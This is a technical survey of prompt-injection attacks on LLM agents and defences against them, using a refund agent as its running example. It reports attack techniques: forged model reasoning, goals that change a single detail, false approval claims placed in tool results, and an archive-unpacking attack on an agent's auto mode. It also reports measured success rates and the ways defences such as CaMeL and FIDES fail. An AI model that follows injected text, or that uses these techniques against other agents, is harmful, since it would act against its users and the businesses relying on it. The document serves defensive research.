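AgentDyn has 560 security cases and 60 tasks, which take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. Without defences, the standard attack succeeded in 37.8% of cases against GPT-4o, 20.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 11.9% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Li and colleagues concentrated on older models because developers have probably trained newer ones on this attack. A low attack success rate against a new model may therefore mean only that the model saw similar text in training.

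AutoDojo adapts its attacks to the defence by having a language model rewrite the injected text several times, guided only by whether each version succeeded. PIGuard, a filter that detects injections, blocked all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but the rewritten ones succeeded in 28.0% of cases. On AgentDyn, PIGuard also blocked helpful instructions because it couldn't distinguish them from hostile ones. With no attack present, this cut the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed from 53.3% to 10.0%.

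Another gap is that most of AgentDojo's injected goals have little to do with the user's task. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang et al., 2026) tested goals that keep most of a correct answer and change one part, such as the starting time in a workshop announcement. For a refund agent, the equivalent would be a payment that is correct except for the account number. With three attempts per case, these attacks succeeded more often than fixed, unrelated ones on all seven models, both in language tasks and in agent tasks taken from AgentDojo and AgentDyn. The difference was clearest for Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained specifically to resist injections. On language tasks, attacks on it succeeded 3.2% of the time with the fixed goals and 36.7% of the time with goals that made the answer incorrect.

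MetaPI generates attacks for existing benchmarks of agents' abilities, so that security tests can keep up with those benchmarks. Wang and colleagues produced 183 attacks on 107 tasks from three benchmarks, then used a language model to improve the text of each attack in up to 12 rounds. Without defences, the attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 44–50% of cases, depending on the benchmark. On AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 were more resistant, but the attacks still succeeded in more than 20% of cases. An attack on a tool call counted as a success if the agent requested the harmful call with the right arguments, even if the call then failed.

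Anthropic has reported much better results for its own products. Willison describes a test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Code running Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, ran the test with 72 attack scenarios that Anthropic had not been given. This doesn't contradict the other result for Sonnet 5, because Claude Code ran in its auto mode, in which a separate model reviews each action before it runs. In August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that worked about 80% of the time with Opus 5. The attack led Claude to unpack an archive and run a program, which then loaded a hostile file from the archive. Claude never obeyed a hidden instruction, so a test that contains only injected instructions could miss this kind of attack.

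An agent's exposure to attack also depends on how the user words the request. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and told the agent to do whatever the content required. For example, "Refund order 4417 if it arrived damaged" specifies the action and leaves the agent to look up the amount, while "Deal with this customer's email" lets the customer's text determine the action as well. The shop's staff can therefore reduce the risk by saying what they want done.

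## How models tell data from instructions in a tool's output

An injected passage in a customer's email does harm only if the model acts on it. Model developers therefore try to train models to use tool results as information without obeying commands inside them. For order 4417, a well-trained model would consider the customer's description of the damage and ignore an instruction to pay money into a stranger's account.

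This defence requires little from the harness and can handle cases too varied for fixed rules, such as a file of instructions that the user wants the agent to follow. But the model has to recognise an attack by reading the attacker's text, and well-written text can mislead it.

### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI's Model Spec assigns each instruction a level of authority that depends on its source. An instruction at a higher level overrides a conflicting one at a lower level. OpenAI (2025) defines five levels and a category for text that has no authority:

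| Level | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Rules in the Spec that nobody can override | Don't give out a private person's phone number |
| System | OpenAI's other rules and its system messages | A stricter rule for younger users |
| Developer | The company that builds the agent | Never refund more than the customer paid |
| User | The person giving the agent a task | Refund order 4417 if it arrived damaged |
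| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec that context can override | Avoid swearing |
| No authority | Tool results, the model's own earlier messages, quoted text, images and attached files | The customer's email |

The model first collects the instructions in the Spec and in the system, developer and user messages, leaving out anything in quotation marks. It then drops any that conflict with a higher-level instruction, any that a later message at the same level replaces, and any that look like mistakes. A command in a tool result counts only if one of the remaining instructions delegates authority to that result. Claims of urgency or clever arguments in the email should make no difference, because lower-level text shouldn't affect how the model interprets higher-level rules.

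OpenAI's first Model Spec, from 2024, ranked tools last in authority, below users, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. It already required models to treat instructions in tool outputs as information. An October 2025 change, listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), allows relevant tool outputs to have implicit authority when this matches the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects.

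The newest version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the new version reorganises the rules around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old and found the chain of command essentially the same. The new version lists manipulation by third parties as a separate kind of risk. It also moves the rule about controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, so a user can now explicitly override it.

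OpenAI's Model Spec has new guidance on memories, earlier conversations and context from tools. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, considers this the most interesting part for teams that build agents. According to Mowshowitz, the model should use such context to adapt its answers but shouldn't let it override the details of a request. For example, an old conversation showing that a shop usually gives store credit shouldn't change an instruction to send money.

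Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, takes a similar position. It distinguishes Claude's principals (Anthropic, the company that builds the product, and the user) from other sources such as documents and tool results. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them, but decide what to do based on its principals' guidance. The constitution treats reliability separately. Claude may trust a well-established programming tool unless there is evidence of a fault, and should be more sceptical of a low-quality website. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the two documents have moved further apart.

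### Instructions that the user wants the agent to follow

A coding agent that ignored all instructions in tool results couldn't complete the tasks in a to-do file when a user asked it to, because the file reaches the model as a tool result. Users also often delegate authority to files without mentioning them. For example, OpenAI expects a coding agent to follow a project's README and AGENTS files, which describe the software and how to work on it, even when the user has only asked for a new feature.

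The 2025 Spec gives four ways to treat an instruction in a tool result. In the examples below, a staff member has asked the refund agent to follow the returns policy on the shop's internal wiki.

| Instruction | Treatment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly unrelated to the task | Ignore it | The customer's email asks the agent to forward the mailbox |
| Clearly intended and low risk | Follow it | The policy asks for the order number in every reply |
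| Possibly intended, with serious side effects | Ask the user | The policy page requires all refunds to go through a new account |
| Any other case | Make a best guess and point it out in the final answer | The policy contains two different reply templates |

To choose between these, the model should consider which tool call produced the text, how trustworthy the tool is, and how much the user knows about the content and controls it. OpenAI considers an AGENTS file in the current project more trustworthy than an unknown text file in a downloads folder, and considers a random web page not trustworthy at all. The model can judge this only if the developer has described the tools well enough.

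A user may also delegate authority to a page that someone else has since changed. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the agent to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, but an attacker has added steps that turn off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrator access. The agent should report these steps and ask for confirmation, since the user probably hasn't seen them.

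Delegation can also cover only part of a text. For example, a developer may let a shop's customers set the style of its assistant's replies but not their substance. One customer writes in their preferences that the assistant should end each reply with a thank-you line and grant any shipping discount they ask for. The assistant should add the line and refuse the discount.

An agent can become nearly useless if it ignores legitimate instructions, as the AgentDyn tests showed with a filter that blocked them. An agent can also ask for confirmation too often. OpenAI warns that if it does so for trivial actions, users may start approving every request out of habit.

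### Training a model to rank instructions

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a training method for this in a 2024 paper, *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They generated examples in which the instructions at different levels are compatible, and trained the model to follow all of them. They also generated examples in which a lower-level message contains a conflicting instruction, and trained the model to respond as if that instruction weren't there.

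A training example for the refund agent could work like this:

1. Take a run in which the agent reads the customer's email and correctly requests a payment of $48.20.
2. Add an instruction to the email that asks for payment into another account.
3. Train the model to produce the original payment request despite the added text.

A model trained on such examples might wrongly learn to refuse to act whenever two instructions conflict, or to ignore anything in a tool result that looks like a command, including the user's to-do list. IH-Challenge, a training set from Guo and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), is meant to prevent this. Its tasks are simple apart from the conflict, so a failure is more likely to come from following the wrong instruction than from a lack of ability. Ordinary code grades the answers, and the tasks are designed so that refusing everything doesn't earn a high score.

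Models may also resist injected instructions because they have memorised common attacks. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, distinguish two ways a model can resist a web page that asks it to send out a file of passwords. It may recognise that the text came from a tool and so has no authority, in which case the wording makes no difference. Or it may recognise a request for passwords as a common attack, in which case it can still fail when an attacker asks for something unfamiliar.

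Developers can reduce their reliance on familiar attacks by continually producing new ones. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model trained through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI uses it to find weaknesses and fix them before a wide release. The company developed it partly because its latest models had already reached the top of commonly used robustness tests, so those tests could no longer measure improvement.

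### Marking untrusted text

A model can apply the hierarchy more easily when the start and end of untrusted text are marked. OpenAI advises developers to put such text in a special block for untrusted content where one is available, and otherwise in JSON, XML or YAML. In JSON and XML, the harness also has to escape certain characters, or replace them so that they aren't read as the end of the block. Otherwise a customer could put a closing mark in an email, and the text after it would seem to come from the developer.

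Spotlighting, a set of methods that Hines and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes the boundary more visible without retraining the model. The harness changes the form of the untrusted text, and the system prompt explains that text in this form is data. The three variants look roughly like this:

```text
original:      The teapot arrived broken
delimiting:    << The teapot arrived broken >>
datamarking:   The^teapot^arrived^broken
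encoding:      VGhlIHRlYXBvdCBhcnJpdmVkIGJyb2tlbg==
```

Delimiting marks only the start and end of the text, so an attacker who guesses the delimiters can imitate them. Datamarking puts a marker between all the words, so every part of the text is marked as data. Encoding makes the text look nothing like an instruction, but the model has to decode it correctly, and a weaker model might misread a detail such as an order number. The harness should transform only the copy in the context window and leave the stored record unchanged.

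StruQ and SecAlign, two methods from 2025, train the model to expect instructions and data in separate channels. In StruQ, reserved markers separate the channels, and a filter removes these markers from the data so that an attacker can't forge them. Some training examples have instructions injected into the data, and the correct answer follows only the real instruction. For such inputs, SecAlign trains the model to prefer an answer that follows the real instruction over one that follows the injected instruction.

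Developers who use a model through an online service usually can't retrain it this way. A strict data channel also has no obvious place for a to-do file, which is tool data but which the user means as instructions. The training may not cover subtle attacks either. In tests by Gong and colleagues, the injection-resistant model, Meta-SecAlign-70B, rarely pursued unrelated goals, but attacks that changed only one part of a correct answer often succeeded.

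### Role confusion

Chat software puts role tags around each message to identify its source. Ye and colleagues examined whether models tell who is speaking from these tags or from the style of the text.

Ye and colleagues looked at a model's internal state, a long list of numbers that it computes for each token. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to estimate from these numbers which role the model has assigned to the token. In real conversations, users' messages have user tags and also sound like users, so a probe trained on them could learn to recognise the style. The researchers therefore put the same passages of ordinary web text inside tags for five roles (system, user, private reasoning, assistant and tool), so that the probe could learn only the effect of the tags.

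They then used the probe on a gardening conversation that gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, had processed with different tags. The table shows how strongly the probe still identified the model's own reasoning as reasoning.

| Tags in the conversation | Average probability of the reasoning role |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| User tags around everything | 85% |

When the researchers put user tags around everything, the probe gave the reasoning text only a 2% probability of coming from the user. Tool tags also had little effect. When the researchers placed text written in a user's style inside tool tags, the probes for four models gave the user role a probability of 76–88% and the tool role less than 20%. A model may therefore represent a line in the customer's email that sounds like the staff member much as if the staff member had typed it.

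Ye and colleagues also designed an attack that imitates the model's private reasoning. Another model writes a passage in the target's style concluding that the harmful request is acceptable, and the attacker adds it to a message or a web page. In one test, an agent with command-line access had to summarise a page containing an attack meant to obtain a file of secrets. Ordinary injections succeeded in 26% of attempts against gpt-oss-20b and 0–2% against every other model. With forged reasoning, the rate was 56–70% for every model.

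The forgeries' success depended much more on their style than on the quality of their argument. In a chat version of the attack, forgeries with absurd reasons, such as the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded in 60% of cases, compared with 63% for plausible reasons. When another model reworded the forgeries to remove the target model's typical phrasing but keep the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%.

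This rewording test is good evidence that the attack works because of style. In 1,000 attempts to steal data with ordinary injections, the success rate rose from 2% for the texts that the probe scored as least confusing to 70% for the most confusing. This is only a correlation, and a text that sounds more like a user may also give a clearer command, which could explain part of the increase. The forgery tests used models from 2025, including the GPT-5 family, so the exact rates may not apply to current models.

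If models rely on style to this extent, changing the text should protect them better than changing its tag. Datamarking changes the text, though an attacker may find wording that still works with the marks in place. A harness could also have a second model reword each email before the agent reads it. But that model would be exposed to the attack, and the agent would no longer see the customer's exact words, which might matter in a dispute.

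### When a tool result makes an attack easier

Since tool messages have the lowest authority, a developer might try to make untrusted text safer by presenting it as a tool's output. A small 2026 study tested this with language models that grade other models' answers. The attacker controlled the answer and wanted it to get a good grade. The attacker's text appeared as the result of a mock tool call in the tool condition, and as part of an ordinary message in the comparison conditions.

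The study covered seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and three grading tasks:

| Task | The attack succeeds if |
|---|---|
| Mark the answer to a school mathematics problem as correct or incorrect | The model marks a text without a solution as correct |
| Score an answer from 1 to 10 | The score is at least 5 |
| Choose the better of two answers | The attacker's answer beats the reference answer |

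An attacking model revised its text over seven rounds, and the researchers repeated this 18 times for each grading model and prompt layout. A single text then had to work on every question.

On the mathematics task, the tool layout usually made attacks more successful. Only with Gemma 4 did attacks tend to succeed less often, and not consistently. On the other two tasks, the layout didn't reliably help any model and made some easier to attack. Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to benefit on the scoring task, where attacks succeeded over 20 percentage points less often, but the researchers excluded that result because the model often failed to give a score in the required format.

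This layout did much better in an earlier test in the SecAlign paper, where attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 1% of the time. That test used one model and a fairly simple attack that didn't adapt to the defence.

Training may explain why models follow instructions in tool outputs. The result of a lookup or program is usually more accurate than the model's own memory or the user's guess, so the model learns to rely on tools. But the instruction hierarchy requires it to give instructions in those results no authority. A single tool role conveys both where the text came from and how far to trust it, and the model may confuse the two.

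Some of the results fit this explanation. The successful texts typically repeated the desired grade, then either claimed that someone had already checked the answer or imitated a person with authority. A claim of an earlier check is more believable in a tool result. Warnings also worked less well there. For GPT-5.4 on the mathematics task, the best quarter of attacks in the tool layout succeeded about 97% of the time or more. Adding a warning about the untrusted text to the tool layout lowered this threshold only to 86%. When the text was in an ordinary message, a warning in the system message lowered the threshold to zero.

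Other evidence doesn't fit so well. Ye and colleagues' results can explain why a tool tag doesn't help, but not why it would make attacks easier. In Bronder's third experiment, the model adopted false records from plain text as readily as from tool results. When the researchers set GPT-5.4-mini to medium reasoning, the tool layout no longer made it more vulnerable on the mathematics task, although attacks in that layout still succeeded in 27% of cases. They reused the old attacks for this check, so new ones written against the reasoning model might have succeeded more often.

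The explanation therefore remains plausible but untested. In a grading task, a false statement that an answer has passed a check is both evidence and an attempt to influence the grade, so a model that never obeys instructions in tool results could still believe it. A direct test would compare texts containing only false facts with texts containing only commands, in both layouts. If training to rely on tools is the cause, the tool layout should make the false facts much more effective but have little effect on the commands.

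For the refund agent, a false statement that the payment company has approved a larger refund may thus be more dangerous than an open command to pay it. Moving a customer's text into a mock tool result does not reliably defend against either. The study used artificial calls in a single prompt, so results may differ with real tools in a long agent run.

One proposal is to mark each tool result to show whether the agent may follow the instructions in it. A to-do file would be marked executable and a customer's email non-executable, regardless of how reliable each is as evidence. Current models have no standard mark of this kind, so developers would need to train them to respect one.

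### How well current models resist injection

Published scores for resisting attacks are now high, especially for direct attacks, which come in the user's own messages. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. A refund agent mainly faces indirect attacks, because the customer's text reaches it through a tool.

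GPT-5.6 models resist indirect attacks only slightly better than the previous generation did. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in August, indirect attacks on these models succeeded 2.94–3.77% of the time and direct attacks about 0.05% of the time. Small differences between such reports may be due to changes in the tests.

Independent tests give less favourable results. On 28 July 2026, McCauley, Kan and Martin published IH-Benchmark, which tests whether models follow the instruction hierarchy. *IH-Benchmark and the Instruction Hierarchy Gap* (2026) reports a considerable gap between the intended ranking and what models do, focusing particularly on coding agents that obey instructions in tool outputs.

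Scores also fall when attackers can study a defence and revise their text. Ye and colleagues write that people and adaptive programs routinely succeed close to 100% of the time against models with almost perfect benchmark scores. They cite 2025 tests by Nasr and colleagues, who attacked twelve published defences, including spotlighting and StruQ. Models have probably improved since then because developers now train against automated attackers such as GPT-Red, but a developer's own attacker can't try everything an outsider might.

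All 720 injection attempts failed in the Claude Code test, but a second model reviewed each action, so the test doesn't show how well the Claude models resist injection by themselves.

A failure rate of 2.87% can still be too high for payments. If each new text has that chance of success and the attempts are independent, a customer who sends 25 different texts has about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once.

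A real customer may write weaker attacks than those in OpenAI's tests, and the shop may notice 25 strange emails. But a determined attacker can first try texts on the same model elsewhere and choose the most promising. TechRepublic recommends that application code check every tool call against the user's permissions and that a person approve every payment. Neither check depends on the model recognising the email as an attack.

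## Tracking labels and limiting what untrusted output can influence

A harness can also be designed on the assumption that an attacker will sometimes fool the model. It tracks where each value came from, and before a sensitive call, ordinary code checks whether those sources are allowed to influence it. Even if an instruction in the customer's email fools the model, the payment step won't accept an account number that came from an email.

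Security researchers call this information-flow control. It is much older than LLMs, and Dorothy Denning published a mathematical model of it in 1976.

### Labels and the rule for combining them

Each piece of data has an integrity label (in the simplest version, "trusted" or "untrusted") and a confidentiality label (such as a list of permitted readers). The harness stores both labels separately from the text so that an attacker can't edit them.

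A value derived from several others takes the most restrictive label among them. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, write this combination as ⊔:

```text
integrity:         trusted ⊔ trusted      =  trusted
                   trusted ⊔ untrusted    =  untrusted
confidentiality:   {A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D}  =  {B, C}
```

If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both.

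A model's reply may depend on anything in its prompt, so by default the reply takes the combined label of the whole prompt. A single untrusted email in the context window therefore makes every later tool call untrusted.

The labels take effect when the model requests a sensitive call. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies:

- A call with consequences, such as a payment, may run only if the decision to make it and its arguments are trusted.
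- A call that sends data out may run only if everyone who will receive the data is a permitted reader.

If a call fails the check, the harness refuses it or asks a person. The confidentiality policy limits the damage from an injection but doesn't stop the injection by itself. An injected instruction might still make the agent send a message, but only to people allowed to read its contents.

### Labels for order 4417

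The harness labels each field of a tool result separately.

| Value | Source | Integrity | What it may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order number | Staff member | Trusted | Which order to refund |
| Price | Order database | Trusted | The amount |
| Original card | Payment company | Trusted | The destination |
| Whether the goods were damaged | Customer's email | Untrusted, yes or no | Whether to pay |
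| Everything else in the email | Customer | Untrusted | Nothing |
| Delivery note | Customer, through the order database | Untrusted | Nothing |

Under the strict rule, the shop could never pay this refund because the decision depends on an untrusted email, so the policy needs an exception for one yes-or-no answer. Researchers call this endorsement, which means treating untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose.

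A customer can exploit the exception by lying about the damage or by writing a passage that makes the model answer "yes" regardless. In both cases, the shop pays $48.20 to the card used to buy the goods. The email can't raise the amount or change the card.

Labels are harder to assign inside a prompt because a model processes its context as one stream of tokens, which may come from several sources. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists deciding which parts to label separately as an open challenge.

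### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the email

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds on the Dual LLM pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In that pattern, a privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model without tools processes that text instead.

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains a flaw that the DeepMind researchers found in this pattern. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model makes the right plan and has the quarantined model extract the address. An attacker's text in the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, so the document goes to the attacker even though the plan hasn't changed.

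CaMeL therefore tracks the data as well as protecting the plan. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts, which would handle the refund like this:

1. The privileged model reads the staff member's instruction and writes a program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and stores their results in variables. The privileged model doesn't see the contents.
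3. When a step requires understanding text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which has to answer in a set format.
4. The interpreter attaches tags called capabilities to each variable. They record the variable's sources and permitted readers, and derived values inherit them.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as an ordinary Python function inspects the arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call.

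The program for order 4417 might be:

```python
order = order_lookup("4417")
payment = payment_lookup("4417")
email = find_complaint("4417")
damaged = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Does the customer say the goods arrived damaged?",
    email, answer_type=bool)
if damaged:
    refund(amount=order.price_usd, card=payment.card_ref)
```

If the email contains an instruction to forward the mailbox, the agent can't follow it, because the program has no forwarding step. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can determine which of the program's existing branches runs, such as paying or not paying, but can't add a new one.

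*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a formal guarantee that, in labelled programs of this kind, changing untrusted input can't change any value that tests as trusted. So an amount that passes the check is the database's price, whatever the customer writes.

Willison notes that the design also improves privacy. The company that runs the privileged model never receives the tool results, and the quarantined model can be a smaller one running on the user's own computer.

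CaMeL checks its policies only as the program runs, so it may discover at the last step that a required approval is missing. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before any tool runs. One of its rules fits the refund closely:

```text
AG( call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted) )
```

On every path through the program, a call that sends money must take neither its recipient nor its amount from an untrusted source. If a path breaks this rule, CaMeLoT describes the path to the privileged model, which can repair the program. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

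### FIDES: hiding untrusted values behind variables

CaMeL's planner has to finish its program before it learns anything from the tools. Costa and colleagues' system at Microsoft, FIDES, plans one call at a time and shows the planner trusted results as they arrive:

1. A tool returns a result with a label on each field.
2. The harness compares these labels with the label of the planner's context. The trusted price goes into the context as text. The body of the email would make the context untrusted, so the harness stores it in a variable and shows the planner only a name, such as `#read_email_0.body`.
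3. The planner can pass the variable to another tool by name, much as with the reference wrappers described earlier.
4. To extract a fact, the planner sends the variable to a quarantined model and specifies the type of answer. The answer goes into a new variable with its own label.
5. If the planner has to see a value before it can choose the next step, it calls `inspect`. The value then enters the context, and the context takes on its label.
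6. The harness checks the policy before every tool call.

If the planner reads the whole email, it can no longer make a payment. FIDES avoids this by including the type of an answer in its label. The types are ordered by how much information they can carry, from yes or no, to a choice from a fixed list, to free text. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, which is too little to contain an instruction, so a policy can let the planner read it and still pay.

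FIDES guarantees only that data doesn't flow directly to the wrong place. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls may still learn, for instance, that the customer reported damage. Costa and colleagues consider a guarantee against such indirect leaks too restrictive to be practical.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) generalise these ideas in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current kinds of language model, so each of their six patterns limits what an agent can do. Once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

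| Pattern | How it works | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it arrives in a tool result |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading any results | Change the content of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | An isolated model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, and a later step combines the answers | Falsify the answer about its own document |
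| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans and handles untrusted results only by name | Falsify the values that the quarantined model extracts |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Falsify values that no policy checks |
| Context minimisation | The harness removes text, such as the user's request, once the model no longer needs it | Affect the steps before the removal |

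CaMeL is an example of the code-then-execute pattern. Such patterns suit a refund agent because its task is narrow, but they would make a general assistant much less useful.

A restricted format must be narrow enough to keep out harmful commands. For coding agents, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest converting untrusted documentation into a strict description, with method names of at most 30 characters. In a commentary that shares their paper's title, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) wonders whether an attacker could fit a harmful command into a method name that short.

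### Results on AgentDojo

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all of the attacks.

Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with an ordinary agent, running both on GPT-4o with and without policy checks. After they corrected AgentDojo's scoring errors by hand, 152 attacks had succeeded against the ordinary agent without checks and 21 against FIDES without them. No attack succeeded against either agent with checks. Hiding text in variables, as FIDES does, therefore prevented most attacks, but the checks were needed to stop the rest.

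The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

With checks on, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the ordinary agent, and 16 more when both used the reasoning model o1. Costa and colleagues attribute the improvement to o1's better use of the variables.

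The perfect security score depends partly on how fields were labeled. The evaluation marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, but a real shop has to label fields without knowing where an attack will appear. The evaluation also left out the restricted answer types, so it doesn't test the yes-or-no exception that the refund relies on.

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from Carnegie Mellon University, assumes that each step depends on only part of the context. A screener, either a second language model or a small neural network that uses an open model's attention scores, estimates which parts matter for the next step. The harness combines the labels of those parts, then blanks out every part whose label is more restrictive than the combined one before the agent's model chooses its next call. If the screener wrongly marks the customer's email as irrelevant,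 the model can't read it. The mistake may ruin the task, but it doesn't let the email influence the agent without its label being counted.

In 629 AgentDojo cases with GPT-4o, RTBAS blocked every attack that broke the policy. Compared with an undefended agent under attack, it reduced task completion by less than 1% with the language-model screener and 3% with the attention screener. Without an attack, the reductions were 10% and 7.4%, respectively.

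Task completion in the Slack setting fell to 22% and 33%. Those tasks often require the agent to read an outside website and act on it. Zhong and colleagues think a person should approve such actions, but the test setup blocked those calls without requesting approval. RTBAS also roughly doubled the running time and cost of the banking tasks.

In one workspace case, RTBAS didn't track the injected text because the text was in a field labelled as trusted, on the assumption that the user had written it. The system's guarantee depends on the labels being correct.

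The results for CaMeL, FIDES and RTBAS come from different labels and policies, so they don't show which system is best. They may also overstate how much the checks hinder agents. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the undefended agents in such tests act without asking, while real products often ask a person before each consequential action. When they counted only tasks completed without any approval, an ordinary agent using o3-mini completed 24.3% and FIDES completed 50.1%.

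Their own system, PRUDENTIA, reached 59.1%. It gives the planner information about the labels and policies so that it can avoid reading untrusted text unnecessarily. The planner can also ask the user to endorse a document instead of approving each action. The user can then approve a to-do list of ten tasks with one decision instead of ten, but a user who endorses the list without reading it approves everything in it.

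### When labels spread too far

The ordinary agent dropped from 93.3% to 20.0% in the Slack setting because one untrusted message affected the label of everything after it, which researchers call label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which analyses over 9,000 abstract tasks, considers two remedies. A developer can divide the system so that fewer contexts receive restricted data, or can add ways to remove a label.

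*Sightline* (2026) tracks labels more precisely by estimating which inputs contributed to a model's output and keeping only their labels. With an agent based on Qwen3-8B, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels and missed a real contribution in 3.9% of episodes. Under a policy like that of FIDES, none of 34 attack calls got through, but this sample is small enough to be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 8%.

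Such estimates bring back some of the uncertainty that labels were meant to remove. If an estimate wrongly rules out the email's influence, and the harness drops the email's label but leaves its text in the prompt, the email can affect a payment unnoticed. RTBAS avoids this by removing the text too.

A system can also let an authorised process change a label, and log the change. In a test reported in *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026), this raised the completion rate for legitimate tasks from 67% to 100%, and no attack succeeded.

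### Tasks whose plan depends on what the agent reads

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that a fixed plan doesn't work if the required steps are in untrusted data. Costa and colleagues found that the right sequence of calls depends on tool results in 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks, 10% of its travel tasks, 43% of its Slack tasks and 44% of its banking tasks. Many banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file. FIDES blocked most of those tasks, as intended, because the file might contain an attack.

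CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn, where more tasks require replanning, and no attack succeeded, according to figures that Ma and colleagues cite from the benchmark's creators. The zero attack rate is weak evidence of security when the agent completes no tasks. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their own AgentDyn tests because it would have needed extensive policies for each setting, so missing policies may partly explain the creators' result.

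Suppose a staff member tells the agent to deal with the customer's email without saying how. The email may call for a refund, an exchange or an answer about delivery. FIDES can handle this by having the quarantined model choose from a fixed list of these three tasks, each with its own policy. The customer's text then determines which task the agent performs but can't add a fourth. A person has to handle any request the developer didn't foresee.

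### False data that stays within policy

Labels describe where a value came from, not whether it is true. Costa and colleagues give the example of an agent that summarises three emails and posts the summary. An instruction in one of the emails can make the quarantined model produce an empty summary. The policy still allows the post because it restricts who chooses the action, not what the summary contains. A stricter policy could require the summary to be trusted, but it would then block every summary of untrusted emails.

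Correct labels don't ensure good judgment either. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent judged a transaction suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password without reading the transaction's untrusted description. The policy allowed this because everything the agent had read was trusted.

The remaining problem with the refund is that the report of damage may be false. Besides asking for a photograph, the shop can limit the number of refunds per customer or have a person review expensive orders.

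### Where labels get lost

An agent can follow its policy and still pass untrusted text to another agent as an instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents that each ran CaMeL. The user asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent read the applicants' data, which contained an injected instruction, and a coordinating agent put the resulting summary into its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the data to the attacker.

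Multi-CaMeL defends against attacks by sending instructions and untrusted values between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Agents completed fewer ordinary tasks, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

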